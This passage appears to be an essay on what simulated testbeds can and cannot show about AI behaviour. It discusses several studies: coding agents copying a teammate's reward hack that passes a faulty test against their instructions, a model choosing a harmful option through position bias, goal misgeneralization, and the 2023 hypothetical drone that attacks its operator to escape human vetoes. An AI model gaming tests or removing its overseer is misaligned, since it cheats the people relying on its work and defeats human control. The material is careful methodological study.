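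Some models worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a language model judge counted this in 66% of answers, while a program that compared the numbers counted it in 19%. There is good evidence that this happened, but the measured frequency depends heavily on the counting method.

The model's habit of choosing option A also appeared outside arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. If the harmful option had always been A, a reader might have concluded that training on arithmetic had made the model malicious.

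*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put a language model in a grid world, a setting closer to the original games. The model always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but goal-like objects with no use in the task also influenced its behaviour. The study suggests that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, an agent can bring a misleading association from its training into a testbed, even when the designer didn't build one in.

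These studies show that a language model can learn or carry over the wrong rule even when its reward or instructions are correct. Mishra and colleagues deliberately made option A correct every time, so the results don't show that such failures are common.

### One cheat, copied under controlled conditions

An agent that cheats after its teammate does may have copied the teammate or found the same shortcut on its own. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in 17 experiments with language-model agents. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the design, the number of agents and the expected range of results.

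The agents wrote code to solve programming problems. One test for each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

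When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison alone could mislead, because cheats might cluster on the problems where cheating is easiest. Vaid therefore planted the same cheat in the records of different agents and changed one thing at a time. When the cheat was labelled "accepted", 96% of agents copied it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% copied it. The agents, problems and code were the same, so the added line must have caused the difference.

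The experiments also complicated Vaid's own explanation, that agents treat acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected", perhaps because it showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. A single demonstration of copying would have been consistent with both explanations.

Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which research agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Such a case can reveal a problem nobody had thought to test, and it may be closer to real use than a simple testbed is. Vaid was then able to test one reason the reports might fail. A warning in the team chat worked well if the cheat had no label, and 20% of agents cheated afterwards, but 82% still cheated if the record marked it as accepted.

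Vaid reports that cheating "emerges spontaneously" because 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. But Vaid traced the effect to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The cheating was spontaneous in that no teammate had shown it, but it depended on a sentence the designer had written.

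The results also show that not all agents copy accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw such a cheat. Its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4%, the upper limit of the exact confidence interval for 84 out of 84.

### From one world to many

Showing that one method is better than another requires comparing them in the conditions where people will use them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways to prevent the CoinRun failure. Domain randomisation maximises the average reward over many worlds, while minimax regret minimises the largest regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible reward in a given world.

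Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses up to 10 points in that level but at most 0.01 points on average, so training for the average does little to correct it. Training to minimise worst-case regret counts the loss in that level in full. The study proves that an agent close to the best possible average can still pursue the wrong goal, but one close to the smallest possible worst-case regret can't. In its grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find a policy with regret that low. The proof applies wherever its assumptions hold, but the ranking of methods in the experiments applies only to the worlds tested.

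Rankings often change outside the testbed. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested robot-arm policies in simulation and on hardware, and several ranked differently in the two settings, although the tasks didn't match exactly. Rankings can also change between testbeds. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, whereas in Vaid's experiments the Claude model was the only one that never cheated. The model versions differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general ranking of the two companies' models.

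To say that a behaviour is common, researchers need to know how often the circumstances that produce it arise. If $w$ stands for a kind of world, then

$$P(\text{behaviour}) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,P(\text{behaviour} \mid w).$$

A testbed measures the last term for one $w$. It can't measure $P(w)$, the share of real situations that are like the testbed. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating on one programming problem spread from a single planted cheater until 30% of agents cheated. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. The overall cheating rate would be 3% if a tenth of real tasks were like the first problem and the rest like the second, but 27% if nine tenths were like the first.

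Collections of striking cases also don't show how common a behaviour is. Dharna and colleagues conclude from their anecdotes that a tendency towards unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. But the cases, which come from many fields and more than 100 researchers, are good evidence only that such behaviour isn't confined to one kind of system.

Resemblance between two tasks is a poor guide to whether a behaviour seen in one will occur in the other. Even the hide-and-seek agents' long practice at building shelters didn't help them with a new shelter task. Knowing the tested cause of a behaviour is more useful because it allows a prediction. The CoinRun result suggests looking for any feature that always accompanies the reward in training but might not do so in use, then separating the two and watching what the agent does. A team could try this with a racing drone by moving a gate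 that had always been in the same place.

### Doyle's catch

The main objection to simple testbeds comes from engineering. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010), Alderson and Doyle wrote that simulation tools had made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". They had already argued in 2007, in *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?*, that a system needs robustness to close the gap between a demonstration and the real thing. The safety researcher David Woods later named this difficulty Doyle's catch.

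They argue that making something work in ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to make it work despite faults and changing surroundings. A successful demonstration may therefore come near the start of the work, even though it looks like the end. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a backup flight computer in case the main one broke. Both computers ran the same software, left over from Ariane 4, so a mistake in the program crashed both shortly after the first launch.

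Alderson and Doyle ask anyone who calls a system robust to say which property persists under which changes. By that standard, a CoinRun agent's skill at avoiding obstacles is robust to moving the coin, but its success at collecting the coin is not.

Designers also choose the conditions that produce the behaviour, sometimes down to the square where an agent starts. In one of the grid worlds that Altmann and colleagues built, two agents have to share the work of collecting coins. The researchers placed one agent equally far from two of the coins, which made its choice between them essentially random. They trace the resulting coordination problems to this layout. The result clearly shows how two policies that work separately can fail when combined, but it can't be used to estimate how often warehouse robots will face such a tie.

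Defenders of testbeds can reply that "almost anything" is an exaggeration, since the hide-and-seek agents never built the food fort that the researchers expected. A counterexample also doesn't need to be realistic. One cartoon game level is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward always produces the intended goal. Doyle's catch is therefore only a weak objection to using testbeds for counterexamples. It applies fully when someone shows that a method works in a testbed and expects it to work outside, because the method may have worked only because of one of the simplifications.

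### The drone that didn't kill its operator

In 2023, newspapers and websites around the world reported the result of a simulation that had never been run. According to PolitiFact, the story began at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May, where Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke about autonomous weapons. The Society's published highlights, quoted by the blogger Willison (2023), described "one simulated test" of a drone whose task was to destroy missile sites. In this account, a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who was stopping it.

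Hamilton went on to say that the system then learned it would lose points for killing the operator, and instead attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May 'Kill' Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* quotes these remarks. A War Zone headline described a drone that "went full Terminator" in an Air Force test. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* quotes an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, who denied that the service had conducted any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* recounts that the Society added a notice to its website on 2 June, saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and was describing a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had never run the experiment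 and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Stratton and Kehrt, in a later account for The War Horse, point out that this correction didn't rule the scenario out. A thought experiment can show that a reward favours a strategy, but it can't show that training would find it. The simulated prey that learned to flock, for example, missed a simpler strategy that would have earned them more reward.

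The story also doesn't say whether the drone needed approval before each strike or could fire unless the operator objected. If it needed approval, killing the operator would leave it unable to fire, so the attack helps only under the second rule. Anyone with the code for a real experiment could have looked up which rule it used. The reports also did not include a reward formula, the number of runs or a description of the simulated operator, and readers could have noticed these omissions before the correction appeared.

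### Rewriting a report

The following report is invented, including its results:

In our simulation, two hunter drones learned to ambush their prey, although nobody programmed them to. Teams of drones will soon be able to do the same in the real world.

The passage doesn't define an ambush, so a hunter that happened to be hovering behind a wall might count. The word "teams" suggests coordination, but the passage gives no evidence of it. The last sentence generalises from one simulation to the world at large.

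A better version needs a definition that leaves the result open. The researchers might suspect that hunters wait behind walls because the prey can't see them there, and test this by making the walls transparent. If their definition of an ambush required the hunter to be out of sight, the transparent walls would reduce the count to zero whatever the hunters did. The definition should therefore mention the wall but not what the prey can see. The rewritten report is equally invented:

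In our simulator, two hunter drones learned to wait behind walls for an evader. We trained all three by self-play in an arena 20 metres square with six walls. The simulator includes motor lag but no airflow between drones, and each drone receives the exact positions of any others in view. Both hunters earn 10 points when either comes within 50 centimetres of the evader, which loses 10, and any drone that crashes loses 5. No term rewards waiting or using walls. We call a catch an ambush if the hunter had hovered behind a wall for at least two seconds and caught the evader within a second of its passing the end of that wall. We trained ten pairs of hunters with different seeds and tested each in 1,000 episodes. We decided before training to count a pair as ambushing if at least 20% of its catches were ambushes. Seven of the ten pairs met that threshold (exact 95% interval 35–93%). Ambushes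 made up 3% of catches for hunters programmed to fly straight at the evader, and none of ten more pairs trained with transparent walls reached 20%. The result held with a time step one tenth as long and in a second physics engine. Trained hunters ambushed just as often when their partner moved at random, so we do not describe the behaviour as teamwork. A new evader, trained against the finished hunters, learned to avoid most ambushes by keeping away from the walls. We then used motion capture to fly the pair that ranked fifth of the ten for ambushes on real drones, against an evader that followed a recorded path and could not react. The hunters ambushed it in 5 of 12 flights (exact 95% interval 15–72%). We conclude that this behaviour can occur under this reward, and that walls the evader cannot see through help to cause it in our arena. We have not tested it with onboard sensors, outdoors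 or against a real drone that tries to escape, and we do not know how common it would be in arenas we did not design.
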